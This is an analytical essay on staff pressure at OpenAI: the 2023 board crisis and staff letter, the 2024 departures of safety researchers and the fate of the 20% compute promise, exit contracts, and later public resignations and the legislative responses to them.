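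If the board had refused, many staff would probably have left within weeks, though far fewer than the 747 who signed, and many of those leaving would probably have gone somewhere other than Microsoft. If the signatories were bluffing mainly about where they would go, they were bluffing about the part of the threat that should have worried this board most, because a board with a mission has less to fear from a team that scatters than from one that moves together.

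The directors could not know this in November. Nadella, who was in touch with both sides, testified that he was "very worried that the employees were all going to leave en masse", The American Bazaar reported. He had a reason to sound alarmed at trial, since it made Microsoft's part in the affair look like a rescue. Still, he had set about creating a subsidiary in a day, which suggests he thought at least some employees might leave.

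### Why people signed

Toner gave her explanation in May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*. Very early on, she said, employees heard that either Altman would return at once, unaccountable and with a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She said some fell in line because they were about to make a lot of money from the share sale, while others loved their team, cared about their work or didn't want to lose their jobs. People who had bad experiences of Altman, she added, were afraid to oppose him because he might well return and retaliate.

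That fear would make a signed petition a poor measure of opinion. Once most of the company has signed, those who haven't are easy to identify, and someone who privately agreed with the board had more reason than anyone to avoid being one of them. Business Insider's sources also described pressure to sign. But Toner is hardly a neutral witness on why nearly everybody opposed her, and she wasn't working in the office. There is simpler evidence that employees signed because the directors had not explained themselves, a motive that reflects less well on the board. Lightcap told staff in a memo that the dismissal came from "a breakdown in communication" and not from malfeasance or anything to do with finance, safety or security. An employee who believed this had good reason to think the board had put the company at risk over a quarrel.

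Safety staff signed as well. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, told the jury she signed because she feared that without Altman the employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought then that his return gave the company its best chance of holding together, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms. By signing a threat to join Microsoft, she made the move she wanted to prevent look more likely to the board. Plenty of other signatories may also have wanted the threat to work because they did not want to carry it out.

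Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike, is the best-known case. He said in his deposition that he stopped supporting the dismissal "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." At trial he called his reversal a "Hail Mary". He held about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, but testified that he had not been worried about losing them. He also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

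The board could therefore infer very little from a signature about what the signer thought of Altman or of caution. Someone could sign out of loyalty to him, for the share sale, out of anger at the directors' silence, from fear of standing out, or to keep the technology away from Microsoft. These accounts are too few to show how common each motive was.

### Two views of the mission

The directors thought they were doing what the nonprofit's structure required of them. Toner said they had concluded that they could no longer believe what the chief executive told them. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that six matters had contributed:

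- Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his statement that the internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4 (Toner later learned that it had approved one);
- his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had skipped the safety board's review;
- his failure to tell directors about ChatGPT before its release;
- his allegedly false report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board;
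- his alleged misstatement that the legal department saw no need for a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

Altman disputes part of this account. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" built on existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

Two executives had also brought the directors their own complaints in October, with screenshots. In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. The directors kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. In Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), Toner said the public had settled within hours on a story about safety against progress, which she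 called "not at all connected to reality".

In their letter, the signatories also accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission by the way it had acted, and complained that the directors had replaced Murati within two days, against the company's interests. Murati testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Even Sutskever came to fault the process, telling the court that his colleagues had rushed it, lacked experience and taken "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He also acknowledged in his deposition relying on Murati's account of several incidents without checking it with the other people involved.

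The underlying disagreement was about what the mission required if the decision destroyed the company. A lawyer told Toner that the dismissal might bring OpenAI down and that she would breach her duties if she didn't resign at once. According to Fortune (2023), Toner replied that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission". This is defensible for a charity whose beneficiary is humanity, because it can serve its purpose by shutting down a dangerous project. But the argument is weaker if the project continues elsewhere, as the signatories were threatening. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these weren't such circumstances.

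The directors' case on Altman's candour looks much stronger after the trial than it did in 2023, and the employees' case on the process has held up too. The employees lacked the evidence about his candour, and some of the people who had it were on their side. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. Murati stands by those complaints but says they were about management. Fewer people might have signed if she had defended the decision in public or stayed neutral.

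### What each side got

The day after the deal, Fortune (2023) judged that "the money won". That was true on the main question, since Altman was back, but the signatories did not get everything they had demanded.

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reinstate Altman | He returned as chief executive, but without his board seat |
| Reinstate Brockman | He returned, also without his board seat |
| All current directors resign | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed |
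| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor joined, with the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers |

Altman also accepted that Taylor would oversee an investigation into the events behind his dismissal. He regained a board seat in March 2024, after WilmerHale finished its review. Until then, a three-person board that included one of the directors who had dismissed him could in principle have dismissed him again. When Altman proposed the three names, Microsoft's Smith called the arrangement "too risky". He objected that "Your future would be decided by Larry", whom he considered too mercurial. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement to save the company.

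Other evidence suggests that the new board was less independent than this makes it sound. According to WIRED, Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, although Nadella described their input as suggestions. McCauley testified that she had doubts about Taylor because Altman had previously proposed him for the board and, as she recalled, Taylor had mentioned his many connections to Altman. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, so the outgoing directors never got the public account of Altman's conduct that might have vindicated them.

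Toner maintains, fairly, that the result was neither of the two outcomes employees had heard were the only ones possible. The directors lost control of the company and their decision was reversed, but one of them stayed on the board and they obtained an outside review that the letter had not offered.

### Why the board gave way

Pressure from investors may also explain Altman's return. They and Nadella spent Saturday and Sunday trying to get him rehired, and some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board. On Monday one investor said that legal action could come the next day. But investors had no votes, and on Sunday night the board appointed Shear instead of rehiring Altman. The main changes after that were that Microsoft publicly offered jobs, nearly the whole staff threatened to take them, and Sutskever switched sides. This timing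 suggests that investor pressure was not enough by itself, though it isn't decisive because the legal threats were growing too.

The loss of Sutskever's vote doesn't explain the board's retreat, since three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman were still holding out on Monday evening. His reversal still hurt them, because he was the only one of the four who worked at the company and his memo had set out much of the case. Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign", and when he asked whether it was real this time, she pointed to Sutskever's signature. But Sutskever switched because he thought the company would collapse, so his reversal is better seen as a result of the threatened departures than as a competing explanation for the retreat.

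The board's silence works in a similar way. Nadella said he "never got clarity" about what Altman had done. A fuller explanation might have kept some employees from signing and given Microsoft a reason to hesitate before offering a home to everyone else. Silence alone wouldn't have forced the directors to reverse a lawful decision, however. It did its damage by making the revolt bigger. (An explanation wouldn't have helped with anyone who signed for the money.)

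Some evidence suggests that the directors were wavering before the letter. In the Sunday texts, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and asked why directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Sutskever testified that over the weekend the board also talked to the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. The merger was perhaps the only plan under which the directors could have lost Altman and still had experienced people to run a frontier laboratory.

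The board probably would not have backed down without the staff's threat to leave. Sutskever said under oath that he was influenced by fear that the company would be destroyed, and Toner has said that the directors didn't want it to fall apart either. But the staff had help. Microsoft offered them jobs, executives did much of the organising, and investors' planned purchase of staff shares gave many employees a personal reason to want Altman back. Without those allies, a group of the same size would have had a much harder time forcing the board to back down.

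The number of signatures did not settle the matter on its own. The directors already faced 747 signatures on Monday evening, when a person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that the board was prepared to test whether people would really quit. On Tuesday the directors agreed to a deal that kept D'Angelo on the board, gave Altman no board seat and required an investigation of him. The threat may have frightened them more by then, but they also had to give up less to reach a deal.

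## The 2024 safety departures and what changed at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI lost many of the people best known for working on the long-term dangers of AI. They left one or two at a time, and their reasons varied more than headlines about an "exodus" suggested.

### Who left, and why

Kokotajlo gave the plainest safety reason for leaving. Kahn quotes him telling Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". He told Goldman that he was already thinking of leaving before the board crisis, and that the removal of safety-minded directors after Altman's return "sealed the deal". Saunders had left shortly before him, and by August the two were jointly accusing OpenAI of arguing in bad faith against a California AI safety bill.

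Leike announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024 by writing "I resigned", and gave his reasons that Friday. According to CNN (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about its "core priorities" until he "reached a breaking point", and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024) that he closed by telling the remaining employees he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, and "I am counting on you". He later joined Anthropic.

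Sutskever announced his resignation on the same Tuesday, but he gave no safety reason, so he doesn't count here as a safety-motivated leaver. He said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" and praised Altman, Brockman and Murati by name (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). He said he was leaving for a project that was "very personally meaningful", which Fortune (2024) identified a month later as a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Kahn's sources said that he never came back to work after November 2023 and played no part in directing the Superalignment team.

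Friendly farewells from spring 2024 are weak evidence of why people left. Until 23 May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees in their exit papers that they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It isn't clear whether those terms bound Sutskever, but anyone they bound had a strong reason to be polite or say nothing.

John Schulman, another co-founder, left in the summer and also went to Anthropic. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, attributes his move to a wish to concentrate on safe AI. That wish doesn't necessarily imply a complaint about how OpenAI handled risk, but Schulman was its head of alignment science, and the board had put him on its new safety committee less than three months earlier.

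Brundage's resignation in October was amicable. Meyer reports that he wanted to publish with fewer constraints and thought warnings about AI would carry more weight from someone outside the industry. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. Altman had commented on a draft of his announcement. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models, but he hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence. Meyer also suggests that he left partly because OpenAI had brought in senior policy staff who took over parts of his job, and its new chief economist was about to take over his economics team.

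Rosie Campbell worked on Brundage's AGI Readiness team and left because OpenAI decided to dissolve it. Piedmont Exedra's report of her trial testimony says the company let team members look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted.

Accounts of the exodus also include people who are not clear examples of safety-motivated resignation. OpenAI reportedly fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information, according to Hetzner. Suchir Balaji, who left in August, objected mainly to what he saw as breaches of copyright, although he had also come to think that chatbots did society more harm than good. Meyer includes Murati, who announced her departure in September, in a string of exits, many of them "explicitly or likely" connected with OpenAI's shifting stance on safety. She is an odd fit, since Kahn's sources said she was involved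 in the decisions to refuse the Superalignment team's requests for computing power.

Only a few of the people who left publicly tied their departure to AI risk: Kokotajlo, Leike, Brundage, Campbell and probably Saunders, given what he said afterwards. Goldman names seven more researchers who left after Leike: Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda and Todor Markov. Kokotajlo suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he said he couldn't speak for all of them.

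### How good is the "nearly half" figure?

In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of some 30 AGI safety staff remained at OpenAI. He had already left the company, so he presumably made the estimate with help from friends still there. Goldman reports no list or method for it.

His count of the leavers looks about right. Kahn had counted at least eight safety researchers gone by 21 May, including Sutskever and Leike, and Goldman names eight, including Schulman, who left after them. If the two groups don't overlap, that makes 16, slightly more than the 14 that Kokotajlo's figures imply. (Kahn's eight may include people whom OpenAI dismissed.)

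The starting figure of 30 is less certain and may well be too low, given the size of the Superalignment team alone. If the true number was 50, the 14 departures would be 28% of the group, not 47%. That would still be about twice what ordinary turnover would produce, since a group of 50 would lose six or seven people in eight months at an assumed rate of 20% a year.

In a statement to Goldman, OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute the estimate. The spokesperson said the company was proud of how capable and safe its systems were, and agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI risks was crucial.

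### The company's course before and after

The departures were spread over most of a year, so any dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. Mid-May 2024 is the most useful one because the Superalignment team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team in the same week.

OpenAI kept releasing models. It launched GPT-4o in the week Leike resigned, and Meyer recounts that sources told Fortune staff had only nine days to test the model's safety before the launch. By 28 May the company had begun training its next frontier model, and by mid-September it had released o1. Its one promise of more caution came in a safety update on 21 May, in which OpenAI (2024) said it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". OpenAI's later account of o1's safety review doesn't give the length of the tests, so an outsider can't tell whether the company kept this promise.

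OpenAI's fundraising accelerated. In February 2024 employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). By late October, Meyer reports, it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, 83% higher than in February. Sales of employees' shares and of new shares aren't quite comparable, but the increase is too large for that difference to matter much. Leike's criticisms had been public for five months when the October investors bought their shares.

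There is better evidence about who OpenAI was hiring than about how many people it hired. Fortune (2024) reported in May that new employees often came from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier ones had tended to come from AI research or the safety community. Over the following months OpenAI hired a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to run strategic initiatives. Fourteen people would have been less than 2% of the November 2023 workforce, so their departures would barely have changed the total even if the company had hired nobody.

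OpenAI's published safety rules changed little in 2024. Its Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023, sets out how the company tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI said in May 2024 that, under the framework, it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" risk until safety measures had brought the score back down. An internal advisory group made recommendations, company leaders made the final decision, and the board oversaw them. In September OpenAI announced plans for a more integrated framework. In a report on its voluntary commitments the following February, OpenAI (2025) still described the update to the Preparedness Framework as "forthcoming".

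These measures support the claim that the departures did not interrupt OpenAI's commercial course. But the promise of computing power and the organisation of safety work both looked quite different by the end of the year.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of "the compute [computing power] we've secured to date", spread over four years. According to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn, the team never got anything close to this, and instead received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers could request more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. The team published one notable set of experiments in December 2023, on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but had to shelve more ambitious ideas.

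The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. One source told Kahn that nobody explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing until July 2026 without breaking the promise.

The dispute over computing power came before the departures and helped cause them. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If that source is right, the failed attempt to remove Altman did less damage to the team than the others believed, and the promise was weak even while Sutskever was there to defend it.

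After the departures, OpenAI kept the 20% figure but broadened what it covered. That summer, five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman asking whether the company would honour the promise. Their letter, which is on a U.S. Senate website, cites press coverage of the resignations in its footnotes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a letter that the company would continue to uphold the commitment, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

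This was only a partial reversal, since the 2023 announcement had said that OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But the original promise was for one problem, controlling AI much smarter than people. "Safety efforts" could also include checking new chatbots for rude or dangerous answers, which the company would have to do anyway. When the departures drew attention to the promise, the company responded with a version that is easier to keep.

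### The end of the safety teams, and OpenAI's defence

OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company. On 25 September, it set up a Mission Alignment team under the researcher Joshua Achiam to promote the company's stated purpose, and in October it broke up the AGI Readiness team. It later disbanded the Mission Alignment team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

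OpenAI argued that safety work belonged throughout the company. It wrote in its May 2024 update that this work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that "our investment will only increase over time". Altman and Brockman, replying to Leike, said they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" between safety and model building. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

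The change has some merit, because a separate group may produce research that the people who build models never use. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to it on similar grounds, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Even Kokotajlo acknowledged that some members of the old team had moved to places where they could do similar work.

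A writer for Lawfare drew the opposite conclusion, that the best explanation for dissolving the team was that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. The events of May alone don't establish that, since a company that loses both heads of a small team in one day might merge it with a larger one for ordinary reasons. It is harder to explain why OpenAI also dissolved the AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams.

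The 25 people from the Superalignment team kept their jobs when they were spread across OpenAI, but they lost the ability to complain as a team, a problem OpenAI's defence doesn't address. The team had a leader, a budget and a public promise, so Leike could say precisely what it lacked and reporters could check. Once its members are working in a dozen groups, nobody is responsible for noticing if long-term research as a whole is short of computing power.

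The departures clearly affected when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. It's difficult to imagine the company doing so that week if Leike had still been running it. This was the opposite of what most of those who left wanted.

### The exit terms

OpenAI conceded most fully on the contracts it asked departing employees to sign. The contracts banned them from ever criticising the company and from admitting that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo had, risked losing equity they had already earned. Vox reported on the terms in the week of Leike's resignation, and Altman apologised publicly on 18 May, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

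On 22 May Altman and other executives answered questions about the contracts at a staff meeting. The same day, Vox published leaked documents showing that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, Gizmodo reported. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees, saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them.

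OpenAI would probably not have changed its exit contract in May 2024 without the departures. Only departing employees saw the contract, and its terms stayed secret as long as everyone signed. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February and was already working on it, but a document Vox obtained shows the company still using such terms on 29 April. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," the company said in a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles.

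Whether Altman knew about the terms is still in dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that Markov, by then at Anthropic, swore in a 2025 court filing that Altman had lied to employees about whether he knew. OpenAI gave up a tool it valued if the terms were deliberate, but very little if they were an oversight.

Current employees added to the pressure from the departures. Hundreds of them had a personal interest in the change, because anyone with equity could expect to face the same contract one day, and some objected. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, since it said it had never used the power it was surrendering. It kept one important form of control, because its shares have no public market and it decided who could take part in the sales it organised. When the senators asked it to promise not to exclude its critics from those sales, OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested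 equity.

### The new committee

On 28 May, 11 days after Leike explained his resignation, the board created a Safety and Security Committee. It had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five employees joined them, including Schulman and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's membership might draw scrutiny, given what Leike had said about the company's leaders.

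In September the board made the committee independent of management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, became the committee's chair, and Altman was no longer a member. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The announcement says the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, and mentions no delay.

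The resignations may have prompted OpenAI to form the safety committee, as many people assumed, but there were other possible reasons. CNN's *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt* (2024) made the connection in its headline. The dates fit, and the board was certainly aware of the criticism. However, OpenAI tied the committee to the start of training on its next model, and it had said on 21 May that it would soon share more about its safety practices. The board was also still rebuilding itself after November 2023. A comment quoted by Carrier Management (2024) treated the committee as a sign that OpenAI was finishing its shift to a commercial company, and large companies do tend to have board committees for their main risks.

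OpenAI would probably have set up a safety committee in 2024 anyway, and the departures probably brought it forward and perhaps made it stronger. They may have had more influence on Altman's removal from the committee in September. His membership was an obvious target after Leike's criticism, and the company gave up little by removing him. There is no direct evidence of why the board did so.

### Compared with November 2023

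The employees who left in 2024 were in a weaker position than the signatories of November 2023 on all seven features that should affect how forceful a threat is.

| Feature | November 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 747 of about 770 | About 14 by August, on Kokotajlo's estimate |
| Simultaneity | Nearly all signed within a day | Left over most of a year |
| Threat or accomplished exit | Threat | Accomplished exit, with no condition attached |
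| Shared destination | Microsoft | None: some went to Anthropic, others to a start-up or independent work |
| Who was targeted | A board that feared losing the company | Managers who could reassign the remaining researchers |
| How cheap and checkable the demand was | Easy to check, costly to the board's authority | No formal demand; the main grievances were computing power and culture |
| Whether management joined | Yes, and it helped to organise the threat | No |

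This comparison is too one-sided to show which difference mattered most. The table also leaves out what the staff wanted. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the vast majority of staff had shown in November 2023 that they preferred a more traditional start-up, whose commercial prospects also made employees' equity valuable. That would explain why so few stood up for Leike's team six months later. But people signed the November letter for many reasons, and nobody asked the other employees to sign anything in May 2024.

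In the same week of May 2024, the public learned of two grievances at OpenAI, the Superalignment team's lack of computing power and the company's exit terms. OpenAI gave way on the exit terms within days but never gave the team the 20% of computing power it had promised. The same managers handled both complaints, during the same burst of bad press.

Bargaining theory would predict these differences. Changing the exit terms cost almost nothing, anyone could check the change by reading the new contract, and it benefited nearly every employee. Computing power was scarce, and the product teams wanted it too. Nobody had settled how to measure the promised 20%, and only about 25 people would have received it. This suggests that cost and breadth of support matter a good deal. It is weaker evidence on whether companies resist caution itself, because the dispute over exit terms was about money and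 free speech, and OpenAI may also have feared a lawsuit over them.

### If they had stayed

Comparing OpenAI before and after the departures can't show how it would have behaved if these people had stayed. The company was already becoming more commercial before any of them resigned, and its growth continued on the same path afterwards. That is equally consistent with the departures having no effect and with their having slowed the company slightly, for example through a longer model test that outsiders know nothing about. Competition from Google and Anthropic was also changing over the same months, as was demand for OpenAI's products.

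There are some signs that the leavers had little influence to give up. The Superalignment team had argued inside the company for the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it, and had repeatedly been refused. Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who worked mainly on AGI safety, and that its communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what researchers could publish about risk. Brundage, who was on much better terms with the leadership, also complained of tighter limits on publication. These accounts come from people explaining why they left, who naturally remember the arguments they lost. But Kahn's sources, some of whom still worked at OpenAI, described the refusals of computing power in much the same way.

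Those who left disagreed about whether staying was worthwhile. Kokotajlo regretted not leaving sooner. Brundage encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI as long as they understood that what they did and said there would shape its culture. Leike left but counted on his former colleagues to carry on. If he had stayed, he might have kept the team together for another year, perhaps with no more computing power than before.

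After leaving OpenAI, Leike, Schulman and Markov joined Anthropic, so a rival gained some of the expertise OpenAI lost, and the total amount of safety research may hardly have fallen. The leavers could see that as a good result even if OpenAI didn't change at all. But it makes resignation a weaker form of pressure on a management that cares about the mission, because the work continues elsewhere without OpenAI having to pay for it.

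The events of 2024 also do not show what a conditional threat would have achieved. In April, Leike still led a team of more than 25 people and could cite OpenAI's published promise of computing power. The team could have announced that they would leave together unless OpenAI set a schedule for delivering it. OpenAI's readiness to break up the team in May suggests that its managers could do without the group, though they did try to keep its members. The managers never had to decide what to concede to prevent all of them from leaving at once.

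## Public resignations and pressure from outside the company

Someone who has resigned has no bargaining power left inside the company, but can still give information to people who have power over it. A legislator can threaten a new law, and an attorney general can threaten to block a restructuring. The company can avoid either outcome by changing course. But the former employee gives up control, because an official who takes up the cause decides what to demand and when to settle.

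### Letters and court papers

On 4 June 2024, 12 days after OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism by former staff, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name, and six others signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, to allow open discussion, and not to punish anyone who went public after other routes had failed.

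In September 2025, California adopted rules similar to part of what the letter asked for. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who handle the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The letter may not have led to the law, because legislators were pursuing whistleblower protections in the same months as the signatories. They had included them in an earlier AI bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

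The former employees' court brief of April 2025 addressed a narrower issue, OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. Musk's lawsuit challenged the plan, and twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders, Campbell and Markov, asked the judge to consider their argument that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit staff. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. When the attorneys general of Delaware and California let a revised reorganisation go ahead that October, they required directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security.

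OpenAI reversed its plan less than four weeks after the brief, but it credited talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general had said in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan. Some former employees had also signed the open letter that urged both officials to stop it. The former employees probably strengthened a case the officials were already examining. Their arguments had more influence because the officials could block the plan.

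### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He worked on making models more capable rather than on safety, specifically on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

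Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different things, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon added that the people building AI really believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". If anything, he wrote in a post reproduced in *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), executives toned down their language for the press. In a later post, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026), he said the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".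 He also urged researchers at AI labs to consider calling for "different conditions".

Coxon did not reveal any misconduct. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He had worked there for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His short stay also limits what he could have learned about how Anthropic works. (Critics whom paddo mentions put it at only six weeks.)

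His first post had 115 million views by Wednesday, according to Axios, and 169 million by Sunday, according to paddo. The Associated Press report by Huamani (2026), *‘Gambling with our lives’*, says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That is probably an overestimate, since one person can account for several views, but the audience was still very large.

Several people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence that was clearly on track. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." A third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".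 At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution", and two safety researchers said labs should slow down.

These colleagues mostly confirmed what people inside the labs believed about the danger, not that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and Hubinger said the company was trying its best. Hirschman worried that the people who care most will leave and take their complaints with them, but here one person's resignation prompted others to complain while keeping their jobs. The resignation may have made speaking safer for them, as Granovetter's model would predict. They were also less isolated than a few months earlier, because more than 1,000 staff across the industry had signed a statement in July asking for ways to slow AI development.

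### What happened in Congress

US lawmakers responded within two days. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) described a broader reaction than earlier warnings from AI staff had received, including from members who do not often engage forcefully on AI. The Republican senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, asked for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Their proposals included a special session, a select committee on AI and a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems. House Republican leaders showed no sign of acting quickly, and the House had only four more days in session before the November election.

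Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced the most far-reaching bill, a ban on superintelligence, the week before Coxon resigned, as Common Dreams noted. They unveiled it on 23 September. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need that department's approval before deploying a model to the public. The bill did not yet have a number when Roll Call published *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

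Cruz was working on a less sweeping bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. This work also began before Coxon, since Thune told Reuters in late July that he had been at it "for quite a while". On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. The following Monday, negotiators were still debating its contents, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). They were considering a duty to take reasonable precautions and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Such a law could leave people in the strictest states with less protection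 than before, and Coxon would have had no say in it.

Neither bill had become law by the end of November. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for restrictions were still growing and that states had so far led on regulation. California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed an order on 18 September to speed up an existing law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cappelletti presents the order as one of several moves by possible presidential candidates who wanted to be seen taking AI seriously. Many congressional Democrats had told Solender that they would act in 2027 if they won a majority.

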